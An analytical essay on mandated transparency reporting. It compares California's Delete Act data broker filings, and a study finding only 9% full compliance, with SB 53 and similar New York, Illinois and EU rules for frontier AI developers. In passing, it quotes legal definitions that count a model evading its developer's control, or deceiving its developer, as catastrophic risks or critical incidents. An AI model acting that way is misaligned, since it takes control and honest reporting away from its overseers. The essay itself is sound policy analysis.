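# What the Delete Act's record suggests about mandated safety reports by frontier AI developers

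## What data brokers and frontier AI developers must report

*Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 9% of California's 522 registered data brokers had published every count the law requires of them when their websites were checked in 2025. That record raises the question of how complete and checkable safety reports can be when AI developers write them themselves.

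California's Delete Act of 2023 requires reports from data brokers, which are businesses that knowingly collect and sell personal information about consumers with whom they have no direct relationship. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, requires reports from frontier developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. Both laws rely on self-certification. The company decides whether the law applies to it, writes its own report and vouches for it. But the two laws require very different kinds of writing, which affects how much an outsider can check.

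### The Delete Act

Most people never deal with a data broker and could not name one that holds their data. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe how General Motors sold its customers' driving data to two brokers without the customers' consent. The brokers turned the data into risk scores for car insurers, and many drivers then lost coverage or paid higher premiums.

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018, which voters extended in 2020, gives Californians six rights over data like this. They can tell a business to delete the data, correct it, disclose what it collects, disclose what it sells or shares and with whom, stop selling or sharing it, and limit the use of sensitive information. These rights are little use against a company the person has never heard of, so California also keeps a public registry of brokers. The state Attorney General ran the registry from 2020 through 2023.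 The Delete Act moved it to the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA, now known as CalPrivacy) on 1 January 2024, according to the agency's announcement of a sweep for unregistered brokers.

A business that acted as a data broker at any time in a calendar year must register by 31 January of the following year. A broker that started in 2025, for example, first had to register in January 2026. The CPPA's rules, *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, set a yearly fee of $6,000 and require the employee or agent who files to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the information is true to the best of their knowledge. After 31 January, the broker can update little besides its contact details and web addresses.

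Part of the registration form consists of yes-or-no questions. The statute, in the copy that the legal database Counsel Stack publishes, has brokers declare whether they collect data on minors, precise locations, biometrics or immigration status, among other things. They must also declare whether in the past year they sold or shared data with a foreign actor, with law enforcement or with a developer of generative AI. The rest of the form that matters here is the request metrics, the yearly counts of how many people tried to use their privacy rights and what the broker did about it. Five types of request come from the CCPA:

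- requests to delete personal information
- requests to know what information the broker collects, and to get access to it
- requests to know what information the broker sells or shares, and to whom
- requests to opt out of sale or sharing
- requests to limit the use and disclosure of sensitive information

Requests to correct information are missing from the list, though brokers must honour them. Gueorguieva and colleagues call the omission a potential oversight.

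For each type of request, a broker must report how many requests it received, how many it complied with in whole or in part, and how many it denied. It must also report the median and mean number of days it took to respond. Gueorguieva and colleagues read the law as requiring response times for each type, so a complete filing has 25 numbers. To pass their own test of full compliance, a broker only had to publish the number of requests it received for each of the five types.

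Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.99.85*, a copy of the section that defines the metrics, now includes a sixth stream, which is requests that arrive through the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). DROP is a website, open since January 2026, where a Californian can send one deletion request to every registered broker at once. Brokers had to start processing those requests in August 2026. For DROP requests, they must also break down denials by reason, such as an unverified request or information that the law exempts from deletion.

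A data broker must report the counts when it registers and, by 1 July each year, also post the previous calendar year's figures in its website's privacy policy or on a page that the policy links to. The CCPA already imposed a similar posting duty on businesses that handle the data of at least 10 million Californians, and the Delete Act extended it to data brokers of every size. The Attorney General justified the original rule by saying that public counts would show whether businesses systematically deny requests, and would let academics, consumer advocates and business groups study the data. So the legislature meant outsiders to do some of the checking. But it left them a gap, because a business may include requests from people outside California without counting them separately, as long as it discloses that they are included.

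Data brokers report each year's deletion requests twice, first on their websites and then to CalPrivacy. For example, a broker that received 400 requests in 2024 had to post that figure on its website by 1 July 2025. It then had to give CalPrivacy the same figure by 31 January 2026, when it registered because it had operated in 2025. The lag arises because the registration section requires the metrics that the broker compiled for its website, and in January the latest set is from the previous July. The January 2025 registry therefore held counts for 2023, so anyone who compared it with broker websites in August 2025 was comparing 2023 figures with 2024 figures.

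By the same rule, the counts for 2025 were due on websites in July 2026 and are due in the registry in January 2027. Counts for 2026, the first year with DROP requests in it, follow in July 2027 and January 2028. (The timeline that Gueorguieva and colleagues print repeats its 2027 entries for 2028, apparently by mistake.)

### SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), lists four reporting duties: a published framework, a published report for each new model, risk assessments sent to the state, and reports of critical safety incidents.

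A frontier model here is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply to every developer of such a model, and others only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. All four duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes harm from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice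 to thousands of people, one at a time.

**The frontier AI framework.** A large frontier developer must write, follow and publish a document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and must update it every year, according to ZwillGen (2025), another law firm. Required topics include the thresholds for deciding that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) and the risks of using models inside the company. In the wording that Counsel Stack (2025) reproduces, the document must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, and the thresholds are those "used by" the developer. The state therefore prescribes the topics but lets each developer set its own thresholds.

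**The transparency report.** A developer must publish one when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The contents come in two layers. Every frontier developer gives seven basic facts:

- its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on use

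A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Developers don't need to publish a separate document if they include the required information in their system cards or model cards, the long technical descriptions they already publish for new models.

**Summaries of internal-use risk.** A developer must issue a transparency report when it releases a model to third parties, so a model used only in-house would not require one. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the reporting page of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), quotes a separate provision for internal use. It requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use every three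 months or on "another reasonable schedule". The developer chooses the schedule and must notify Cal OES in writing, but does not need its consent. Because the duty applies only to assessments, how much the developer reports depends on how much assessing it does.

**Critical safety incident reports.** Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event, including a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must instead report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the incident-reporting section, the report form need only ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement"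 of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, and members of the public can also file reports.

These four kinds of report have different readers. Anyone can read the framework and the transparency reports, except what the developer has redacted to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-use summaries. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security.

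The only official information the public will get about the incidents is a yearly Cal OES report, which will give anonymised and aggregated information about those the agency has reviewed. The duty to report begins on 1 January 2027, so throughout the law's first year nobody outside government could learn from the state how many incidents developers had reported.

Cal OES may designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as SB 53's. A developer that declares its intent to follow that document then meets SB 53's incident-reporting requirements by following it, even if the federal rules don't require a report to California.

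### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Two other states have adopted laws similar to SB 53, and both start to apply on 1 January 2027. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in early July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It also requires a yearly independent audit, which California and New York do not. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the audit and framework requirements start on 1 January 2028, and most of the Illinois law's other duties start a year earlier.

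| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
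| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
| State's yearly report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | From 1 January 2029 |

New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's 15-day deadline in its starting point as well as its length. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), starts the clock when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. A company that investigates slowly has more room to argue about when it discovered an incident than about when it had grounds to believe one had occurred.

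New York's RAISE Act and California's law require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes them as identical, and the topics do match. However, a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's text uses only "approaches". It is unclear whether New York's wording will lead to longer documents, but it gives a state official a specific requirement to cite when a framework is thin.

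Illinois keeps California's looser verb but adds a format requirement. Under an engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final bill, large developers must supply the risk summaries in their transparency reports in machine-readable form, so that others can verify claims about the models more easily. The chart in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the same requirement for the signed law. Gueorguieva and colleagues propose a similar remedy for data brokers, whose figures they had to collect by hand from hundreds of differently written privacy policies. The engrossed text sets no separate start date for the transparency report, which would put it at January 2027 with most of the Act, yet the report must summarise assessments made under a framework that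 Illinois does not require until 2028. Developers that already have a framework for California can presumably use that one.

The European Union's counterpart is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act of 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine such schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, shows that the code's safety and security chapter, like the American schemes, calls for a safety framework, risk assessment, mitigation, and publication of the framework, possibly in redacted or summarised form. Its deadlines for reporting incidents vary with severity. The code differs from the state laws in scope. The EU's computing thresholds are lower, and regulators can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. The harms it covers include large-scale manipulation, violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and damage to the environment.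 A European report could therefore be incomplete if it omitted a subject that California doesn't require developers to address.

### Counts, documents and events

The main mismatch between the two groups is that data brokers report yearly counts, while AI developers mostly report documents and events.

A data broker must report a fixed set of numbers, including a zero where nobody made a request. The reported numbers may still be wrong, but anyone who reads the broker's privacy policy can see which ones are missing. This allowed Gueorguieva and colleagues to measure compliance as a percentage.

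A framework has topic headings but no specific fields to fill in. A reader can notice if a developer skipped the security of its model weights. It is much harder to tell whether two paragraphs on the subject are complete, because the law doesn't specify how much detail to give and the reader doesn't know what the company left out.

Transparency reports fall somewhere in between. The seven basic facts form a small grid of their own, and a missing report on a new model is easy to spot because the model's release is public. It is harder to tell whether a modified model needs a new report, because one is due only when the modification is "substantial", and each large developer explains in its framework how it decides that.

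Incident reports differ most from the request counts that data brokers must publish. A broker that received no requests in 2024 still had to publish a count of zero. But the reporting section does not require a frontier developer that had no critical safety incidents in 2026 to file a yearly statement saying so with Cal OES. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish that developer from one that had incidents and didn't report them.

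A report of zero is harder to question when it comes from an AI developer than when it comes from a large data broker. Among brokers that published figures, the median total for 2024 was 3,268 requests and the highest was more than 29 million, so a large broker that reported none would look suspicious. Critical safety incidents involve deaths, injuries or a material increase in catastrophic risk, so most developers could plausibly have none in a given year.

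The internal-use summaries most closely resemble the Delete Act's scheduled reporting. They are due at regular intervals, so a missed one can be noticed. But only Cal OES can notice it, and the developer may have written the schedule that Cal OES has to check against.

The method behind the 9% figure therefore only partly applies to AI developers. To apply it to frameworks and transparency reports, someone must first turn the statute's headings into a checklist and decide what counts as an answer. Calculating a completeness rate for incident reports requires an estimate of how many incidents occurred, from a source other than the developers' own reports.

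## Establishing who has to report

The denominator of a compliance rate should include every company that owed a report. Gueorguieva and colleagues used the 522 data brokers in California's 2025 registry, of which about 48 had published all five counts, which gives the 9%. Brokers that never registered appear in neither number. The study describes the registry as "self-selected", since every company in it had cared enough about the law to sign up. The rate among all the brokers that owed California a report is therefore probably lower than 9%.

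How much lower depends on coverage, the share of companies subject to a reporting duty that appear in the regulator's records. Coverage is hard to measure because it requires identifying the companies missing from those records. For data brokers, other states' registries partly solve this problem.

### Brokers that registered somewhere else

In June 2025 two advocacy organizations, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published a comparison of the state data broker registries. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* explains that in early April 2025 the two organizations collected the records of five registries: CalPrivacy's, the older one run by the California Attorney General, and those of Vermont, Texas and Oregon. They merged the records into one database of 750 broker groups and checked which states'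 registries each broker group was missing from.

| State | Brokers registered elsewhere but not here | Share of the 750 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 291 | 39% |
| Vermont | 309 | 41% |
| Oregon | 475 | 63% |
| Texas | 524 | 70% |

The number of companies breaking the law could be higher or lower than 291, and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse does not present these figures as counts of lawbreakers. The states define a data broker slightly differently, and a company that handles only Texans' data has no reason to register in California. The database also goes back to 2019, so it includes companies that have since left the business after registering in Vermont in 2020, for example. But the brokers with the most to hide are those that have never registered anywhere, and the database leaves them out.

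Some evidence suggests that part of the California gap was real. Between early April and the publication of the comparison, California's registry grew by nearly 100 entries to 522. The deadline had been 31 January, though companies that first became brokers that year had until the following January to register. Unless CalPrivacy was slow to post the filings, most of the companies added were at least two months late, despite a fine of $200 a day for failing to register. The added companies make up almost a fifth of the registry used to calculate the 9% figure.

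We can put a rough limit on how much the known absentees matter. If all 291 owed California a registration and none had published a complete set of counts, the full-compliance rate would be 48 out of 813, or about 6%. Even that would overstate the effect if some of the 291 are among the latecomers already included in the 522. So the brokers that other states know about can't lower the rate very much. Brokers that no state knows about could lower it further, but comparing registries can't show by how much.

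### Brokers that registered more than once

The registry also lists some businesses several times. Gueorguieva and colleagues found separately registered brokers whose privacy policies are identical or nearly so, and call them "silent duplicates." In many cases, neither the registry nor the policies mention any connection between the companies.

Their examples fall into 20 groups with 66 registrations in total, about an eighth of the registry. In some groups the companies are openly related, such as the seven TransUnion companies that share a policy and a set of request counts. One company, Compact Information Systems, registered four times under different trade names. Other groups are more puzzling, such as the five people-search companies, two in California and three in Florida, that run nearly identical websites without referring to each other. Two Virginia brokers, Tunnl and Deep Root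 Analytics, share a phone number, mailing address, email address and request counts, but neither names the other as an affiliate.

The study offers several harmless explanations. The companies may use the same lawyer or template, or they may have merged too recently for the registry to show it. A less harmless possibility is that a business runs several brokers so that a person who gets their data deleted from one still has a record at the others. In December 2025, CalPrivacy similarly warned that some brokers might be hard to identify because they use trade names or websites missing from their registrations.

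A single decision can count many times in a compliance rate. When a parent company writes one policy for seven registered subsidiaries, the study records seven successes if the policy is complete and seven failures if it leaves out a count. The resulting rate could be too high or too low, and correcting it would require ownership information that the registry doesn't collect. Counting subsidiaries separately also makes the two broker totals hard to compare, since the advocacy groups counted 750 groups of brokers while the 522 are individual registrations.

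### Null compliance

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, shows what happens without a registry like the Delete Act's. The law applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose people for promotion. Each employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and gender bias every year. The employer must also post the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

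In late 2023, for *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. Most of the employers were ones that hire Cornell graduates, and the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit report.

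The data can't support the conclusion that 95% of these employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use the same software, the law may apply to only one of them, depending on how much weight each gives the score. Only the employer knows this, and the law gives no one else a formal way to challenge what the employer says about it.

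Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why an employer's website might have no audit or notice on it. The employer may not use such a tool. It may use one but not know about the law, or have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have a finished audit that it has decided to keep private, or have sent its notices by email or post. Or it may have put the documents somewhere the students didn't find them. Some of these are violations and some are not, but the public can't tell which, because it can't tell whether the employer had to report. The researchers call this null compliance. An outsider can count the employers that complied but can't calculate a rate of non-compliance.

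The employers' replies fit this account. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and some of them were surely right. One of the other three said that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law, so posting nothing can even be a sign that the law worked.

Self-selection may also have distorted the published reports. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, and a ratio below 0.8 is a customary warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet in a companion set of interviews, people in the auditing industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that threshold. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. If companies tended to withhold the worse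 results, the published audits make hiring software look better than it is.

The city was poorly equipped to find employers that had not come forward. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit that the New York State Comptroller released in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. Among employers that had come forward, the department reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

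A broker that registers in California declares that the law applies to it, so a missing count on its website is a violation. That is why Gueorguieva and colleagues could publish a failure rate and Wright and colleagues, who had no such registry, could not. Null compliance still applies to brokers that never registered, but it is settled that the 522 registered brokers have to report.

### Which AI developers are covered

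SB 53 leaves less to interpretation than Local Law 144 does because coverage depends on training compute and yearly revenue, not on how a company describes its decisions. The thresholds also appear to cover few companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts estimated in October 2025 that only a few models had crossed the compute threshold. Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, plot such estimates from the research group Epoch AI, and the models on their chart come from companies like OpenAI, Google and xAI. Unlike many data brokers, these companies are well known enough to identify without searching four state registries.

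But developers measure their own training compute and revenue. Outsiders such as Epoch AI can only estimate the compute, and revenue is harder to check for a private company than for a publicly listed one. Revenue is also an odd measure of who is building dangerous models. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post, points out that the law counts all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from AI. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells very little would escape most of the law's duties, whatever models it trains.

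When few companies are covered, one classification error can also change the compliance rate a lot. Misclassifying one broker moves a rate based on 522 companies by a fifth of a percentage point. But if seven of eight covered developers published a framework, the rate would be 88%, and it would fall to 78% if a ninth turned out to be covered and had published nothing. Someone judging AI developers should therefore name the companies whose coverage is uncertain and give the rate both with and without them.

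The set of companies that have to report may change. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, although it can only recommend changes, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, still lists which companies should be subject to it among the choices California has to make. A proposed bill, the Assure Act, would extend the state's AI rules to more companies, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

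### Whether anyone publishes a list

California has no registry of AI developers like the one it keeps for data brokers. None of SB 53's four reporting duties requires developers to register, and there appears to be no official public list of the developers it covers. Cal OES can assemble a partial list from the large developers that send it summaries of risk from internal use of their models, but those summaries are confidential.

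New York comes closer. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says that a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists the statement's required contents, including every name the developer does business under, its office addresses in the state and, for a privately held company, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. California's broker registry lacks that kind of ownership information, which would help explain the silent duplicates. The developers also share the scheme's running costs, so each one that files has a small financial reason to want the others to file.

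The RAISE Act is not yet in force, and it is unclear whether New York will publish the statements. The new office that will oversee the law can make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes, so it may be able to settle the question. If the statements stay private, New York officials will be able to tell a silent developer from an exempt one, but everyone else will face the same problem Wright and colleagues did. It is also unclear whether Illinois will keep a list of any kind.

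On paper, the European Union does the most to establish who has to report. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model crosses the EU's computing threshold for systemic risk, and requires the Commission to publish a list of such models. In California, the list could help identify developers that may have to report under SB 53, but it couldn't establish how many do, because the EU's threshold is lower and the list would include models that SB 53 leaves out.

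### The doubtful cases

Without a list, an outsider has to decide company by company. The large, well-known developers are easy, but four kinds of case are not.

An outside estimate of the computing used to train a model can wrongly put it below the threshold of 10^26 operations. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the initial training run. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to pretrain and another 3 × 10^25 in later stages is therefore over the threshold, but an estimate of pretraining alone would put it under. Developers also have a reason to stay under the threshold, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that they will train to just below it or arrange their business to avoid the revenue threshold. A published framework doesn't prove that a company is covered, since cautious companies sometimes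 follow rules that don't apply to them. Such over-compliance was another reason Wright and colleagues could not work out how many employers the hiring law covered.

It is harder still to establish whether a foreign company has to report if it releases its model's weights for anyone to download. The National Law Review summarises California's law as covering "any person" that has trained a frontier model, which suggests no exception for foreigners, but it is unclear whether California could enforce the law against a company with no office, staff or customers in the state. New York's filing duty applies to models developed, deployed or operated in New York, and it is not obvious whether an open model is deployed there by the foreign developer or by the local business that downloaded it. If such a developer publishes nothing, that is another case of null compliance, since it may have stayed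 under one of the thresholds, may believe that the state's law doesn't reach it, or may be ignoring the law.

Subsidiaries are simpler, at least for revenue, because the $500 million test counts affiliates too. The statute, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines an affiliate as any person that controls the company, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, even through intermediaries. A lab with $50 million in revenue therefore counts as large if its parent earns $2 billion. The test doesn't count the revenue of an investor that owns a big stake without control. It also doesn't settle whose name will be on the report. An outsider who looks for a framework on the lab's website may record a failure when the parent has published one for the whole group, so it makes sense to work out who owns whom before counting a framework as missing.

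The last case is a model that a developer uses only inside the company. The law still covers this developer, because its definition depends on training a model, not releasing it. The definition even includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of one, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also extends to developing, storing and using a model. But an internal model has no public release to prompt outsiders to look for a report. Outsiders will know to look for a developer's framework if it has other models on the market, but they may have no reason to put a company on their list if its only model above the threshold is internal.

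## Checking data brokers' filings for missing items

Once it is clear that a company has to report, the simplest test of its filing is to check whether anything is missing. Gueorguieva and colleagues ran this check on the website of every broker in California's 2025 registry.

### How the researchers read 522 privacy policies

The researchers saved a copy of every broker's privacy policy in June 2025 and again 45 days after 1 July, the deadline for posting 2024 figures. The delay gave late brokers extra time to post. Two researchers read the policies by hand, following a codebook, a set of written rules for what to record. The team had tried to automate the job with web scraping and large language models, but the policies varied too much.

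The readers took the figures from the brokers' websites, although the state's registry would have been much easier to use because it holds every broker's figures in one place. The 2025 registry contained figures for 2023, and the CPPA had replaced the blanks with zeros, so a broker that received no deletion requests looked the same as one that skipped the question. On the websites, the readers could record "none" for a missing count and 0 for a reported zero.

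For each of the five request types, they noted how many requests the broker received, complied with and denied. They also noted the date of the policy, whether the figures covered only Californians, and whether the broker gave a mean or median response time. Under the codebook, a broker failed if it left out the number of requests received for even one type.

Privacy policies don't follow the statute's wording, so the codebook needed rules for interpreting them. Some brokers gave a single figure for "requests to know" where the law requires two. If the broker's description covered both kinds of request, the readers entered the figure for both. Other brokers gave no count of requests to limit the use of sensitive information but said they don't share such information, which the readers recorded as a reported zero. A broker could therefore pass by posting three numbers (for deletion, opt-outs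 and a combined "requests to know") and one sentence about sensitive data. Both rules favour the broker, so the low result isn't due to a harsh reading of the policies.

### What was missing

| Count of requests received | Posted in June 2025 | Posted 45 days after the deadline | Brokers, after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt out of sale or sharing | 32.4% | 53.4% | 279 |
| Delete | 32.0% | 53.3% | 278 |
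| Know what is collected | 32.2% | 52.5% | 274 |
| Limit use of sensitive information | 21.5% | 35.8% | 187 |
| Know what is sold or shared | 12.1% | 35.6% | 186 |
| Full compliance | 6.1% | 9.2% | 48 |

After the deadline, 238 brokers, or about 45%, had posted no counts, and the other 284 had posted at least one. The rise since June was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and Gueorguieva and colleagues describe it as a slight improvement.

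The rise may not be an improvement in compliance, because in June 2025 no broker yet owed the public its 2024 figures. Brokers' websites only had to show figures for 2023, and the codebook's rule was to ignore any figures not explicitly from 2024. If readers followed that rule, the June column shows how many brokers posted early, and the rise shows others meeting the yearly deadline. Finding a real trend would require comparing the same point in two different years.

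The researchers also report that 44% of brokers published figures whose year was wrong or impossible to verify, often because the policy's own date was unclear or too old. It is unclear whether that is 44% of all brokers or only of those that posted something, and how the readers applied the rule about 2024 to these cases. If they applied it strictly, some of the 238 brokers recorded as posting no figures had posted them without a usable date.

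Another 15% of brokers reported how many requests they received but not how many they complied with, which the law also requires, so nobody could calculate how often they complied. Brokers aren't unusual in leaving things out. When the researchers looked at 20 randomly chosen companies that run popular websites and are not data brokers, many had also left out some request types.

### The arithmetic of all or nothing

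A rule that fails a company for one missing item can produce a very low pass rate even if most companies report most items. If posting one count had made a broker no more or less likely to post another, reporting rates of 53%, 53%, 52%, 36% and 36% would have meant that only 1.9% of brokers, or about 10, posted all five.

If the same brokers posted both of the rarer counts, and all of them also posted the three common ones, the pass rate would equal the lowest single rate, 36%, or 186 brokers. The published 9.2% lies between that rate and the earlier one.

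The table fits neither extreme. Brokers seem to decide first whether to post anything. Nearly all of those that post anything include the three common counts, and most of the omissions are in the other two.

The same figures show that 9.2% is too low for the rule in the codebook. The 284 brokers that posted something left out 216 counts in total: 5 of opt-outs, 6 of deletions, 10 of requests to know what is collected, 97 of requests to limit and 98 of requests to know what is sold. Even if each omission came from a different broker, only 216 of the 284 would have been missing a count, and the number would be lower if some brokers left out several. So at least 68 brokers, or 13% of the registry, must have posted all five counts, compared with 48 in the study.

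The most likely explanation is that the researchers applied an extra condition. Their introduction refers to "all six transparency requirements", but the codebook has five counts. The sixth could be the median and mean response times, which CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*, the agency's instruction page for brokers, lists after the same five counts. Alternatively, the readers may have failed brokers that merged the two kinds of request to know, even though the readers entered the merged figure under both. The discrepancy could also be a simple error.

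Another candidate for the sixth item, the number of requests to correct information, can be ruled out because the Delete Act doesn't require brokers to publish it and the codebook has no field for it. Stanford HAI's article about the study, *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data Are Not Following California's Strict Privacy Laws* (2026), mistakenly lists it among six counts that brokers had to publish. The article also describes the 45% as brokers that sent no figures to the state agency, but the study measured what brokers had posted on their websites.

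The share of brokers that posted all five counts was therefore between 13% and 36%, and the 9% figure probably comes from a slightly harder test. Even if the share was 36%, nearly two-thirds of brokers failed. Readers could find the discrepancy only because the researchers published the rate for every item along with the pass rate, and anyone who scores AI developers' filings should do the same.

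Gueorguieva and colleagues anticipate the objection that their standard is too strict, and reply that brokers may not choose which of the law's requirements to meet and that the rate for any single count is still not much above 50%. The table shows that if the law had required only the three common counts, between 263 and 274 brokers would have passed, or 50% to 52% of the registry. Most of the difference between that and 9% comes from the two rarer counts and whatever extra condition the researchers applied. So the objection has some force against the 9% figure, which groups many brokers that posted most of their counts with brokers that posted nothing. But it doesn't weaken the finding that almost half of the brokers posted no counts, because those brokers would fail under any standard.

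### Which brokers reported

The researchers also looked for characteristics that separated the brokers that posted something from those that posted nothing. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic relates to the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant. They tested 12:

- yearly income, number of employees, and whether the broker is a subsidiary
- whether it is based in California
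- whether it collects data on minors, precise locations or reproductive health
- whether it is subject to any of five other privacy laws, such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act

Subsidiaries were more likely to report, the only statistically significant difference among the 12 characteristics tested (p = 0.046). A parent company's legal department could plausibly explain this. But the evidence is weak, because even if none of the characteristics mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one p-value below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Subsidiaries also aren't independent of one another, since those in groups such as TransUnion share one policy.

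Brokers that reported were larger on average than those that did not, with income of more than $402 million against $94 million, and 1,661 employees against 391. These differences were not statistically significant, perhaps because a few giant companies can dominate such averages. The researchers could also match only 239 of the 522 brokers to the business database that supplied the company information.

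The researchers found no sign that brokers holding more sensitive data were more or less forthcoming. This is weak evidence of no difference, because only 4% of registered brokers said they collected data on minors and 2% said they collected reproductive health data. With so few brokers in those groups, the test could have detected only a large effect.

### The same check a year earlier

Greisz, in *Transparency Without Teeth* (2025), had already carried out a looser version of this check. In November 2024, Greisz went through the websites of the 527 brokers then registered in California, looking for their 2023 figures. (The Stanford team's policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026), overlooks this work and describes brokers' compliance as something no other researchers had studied.)

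Greisz counted a broker as reporting if it had posted any figures, including a single total for all requests or figures for the wrong period. By that measure, 293 brokers (56%) had reported and 44% had posted nothing. This makes the later study's 45% more believable. That study's codebook had no field for a combined total, so its readers may have recorded brokers that posted only a total, and some that posted undated figures, as having posted nothing. Greisz's rules avoided both problems and gave almost the same result.

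The brokers that had posted nothing included Moody's, the financial services company, so silence wasn't confined to small or obscure businesses. Some that did post got it wrong in ways that a simple count of reporters would miss:

- RecruitBot gave its average response times but no request numbers.
- SheerID gave figures for 2022.
- S&P Global's figures covered almost 20 months, from January 2023 to 20 August 2024.
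- Dun & Bradstreet had received 13 requests to know and complied with 14.

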